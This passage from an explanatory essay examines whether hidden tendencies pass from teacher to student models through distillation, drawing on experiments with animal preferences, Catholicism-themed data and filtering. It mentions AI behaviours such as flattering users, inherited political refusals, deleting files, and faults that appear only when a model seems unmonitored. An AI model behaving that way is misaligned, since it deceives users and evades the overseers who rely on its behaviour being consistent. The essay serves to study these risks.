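The way researchers measure a preference also matters. Tang and colleagues read exact probabilities, which can detect a rise from 0.5% to 1.3%. Feng and colleagues note that this kind of measure changes before the share of answers naming the animal does. But Blank and colleagues collected 5,000 answers per student, enough to detect a gain of a few points like Llama's, so their null result is unlikely to come from having too few answers.

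Too few training runs are a more plausible explanation for the null results. Among Tang and colleagues' Pythia models that differed in both ingredients, 19% of roughly 26,000 students showed an effect. At that rate, a researcher who trains three students will see no effect about half the time. A published null result from one or two students per animal is therefore consistent with weak transfer, though not with a rate close to the 67.7% measured for Qwen with its own copy.

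The traits also differ. Every successful transfer here involved a simple preference, usually for an animal but for trees or colours in some of Tang and colleagues' tests. Letter counting is a skill and probably requires a more complex change to the weights, so Nemotron's failure to learn it does not conflict with Llama's slight preference for cats.

Prose gives a stronger signal than numbers. Other groups have passed preferences between model families through natural-language answers after filtering out every mention of the preference. According to Feng and colleagues, follow-up studies attribute this to traces of meaning that the filters missed, and their own check supports that view. About one in 200 answers in one set from a teacher that favoured Catholicism contained a word such as "grace", "reverence" or "discernment". A different AI judge, given the same instructions as the original,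 rejected about half of a sample of these answers but only 2% of the others. When Feng and colleagues regenerated the data and let the second judge filter it, students named Catholicism about half as often. That comparison used one training run per setting.

### Which tests resemble a competitor's distillation

Tang and colleagues' most consistent results depend on access to the teacher's probabilities, so they apply to a company that distils its own large model into a small one with a different base, or to anyone who distils an open-weight model and can compute its probabilities themselves. They don't apply to most competitors, who see only the teacher's text. Even with the probabilities, the two models need largely the same vocabulary of tokens, because the calculation compares probabilities token by token. For pairs from different families, the researchers used only the tokens that have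 the same ID number in both vocabularies.

The tests closest to a competitor's situation are those of the Llama student, which gained a few percent, and the Nemotron student, which gained nothing. Both used text and chat models from different companies. Llama also trained on a million lists, which is closer to the millions of exchanges Anthropic has reported than the 10,000 used in most experiments. But commercial students train mostly on programs and long worked tasks, often from several companies' models at once. Mixing teachers would probably dilute any trait specific to one of them, though none of these experiments tried it.

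On this evidence, a hidden tendency is unlikely to reach a competitor's model at close to its original strength. A weak effect could still matter if the trait is dangerous, such as an agent deleting files a few percent of the time. None of the experiments described here tested whether a harmful trait can pass between different base models through unrelated data.

### Tendencies that the answers display

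A competitor's student can pick up a tendency much more directly if the teacher's answers show it. Suppose a model flatters its users in one answer out of three. A student trained on those answers gets a lower loss by flattering too, whatever weights it began with, because the training text itself contains the behaviour. At least one of DeepSeek's R1 students shares R1's political refusals, and it probably picked them up this way.

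Tang and Yen's experiment falls somewhere in between, since its cautious and reckless teachers passed on their attitudes to students with a different base model through answers to science questions.

If a tendency is visible in the teacher's answers, a developer can remove the ones that show it, as far as its reviewers recognise them. Filtering does much less against a hidden signal, but starting the student from a different base model removes most of the effect. A competitor lacks the original's weights, so it starts from a different base model anyway, but it has little reason to filter the answers unless it knows what was wrong with the teacher.

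The visible route is more likely to pass on habits that appear in nearly every answer, such as tone, caution or a way of setting out plans. A fault that shows up only after a rare trigger, or only when the input suggests that nobody is monitoring the model, would seldom appear in the collected text. An owner worried about a particular fault could test both routes without a competitor's help. It could fine-tune two copies of another company's open-weight model, one on a large sample of answers from its own model and the other on a sample with every visible sign of the fault removed, and compare each with a control.
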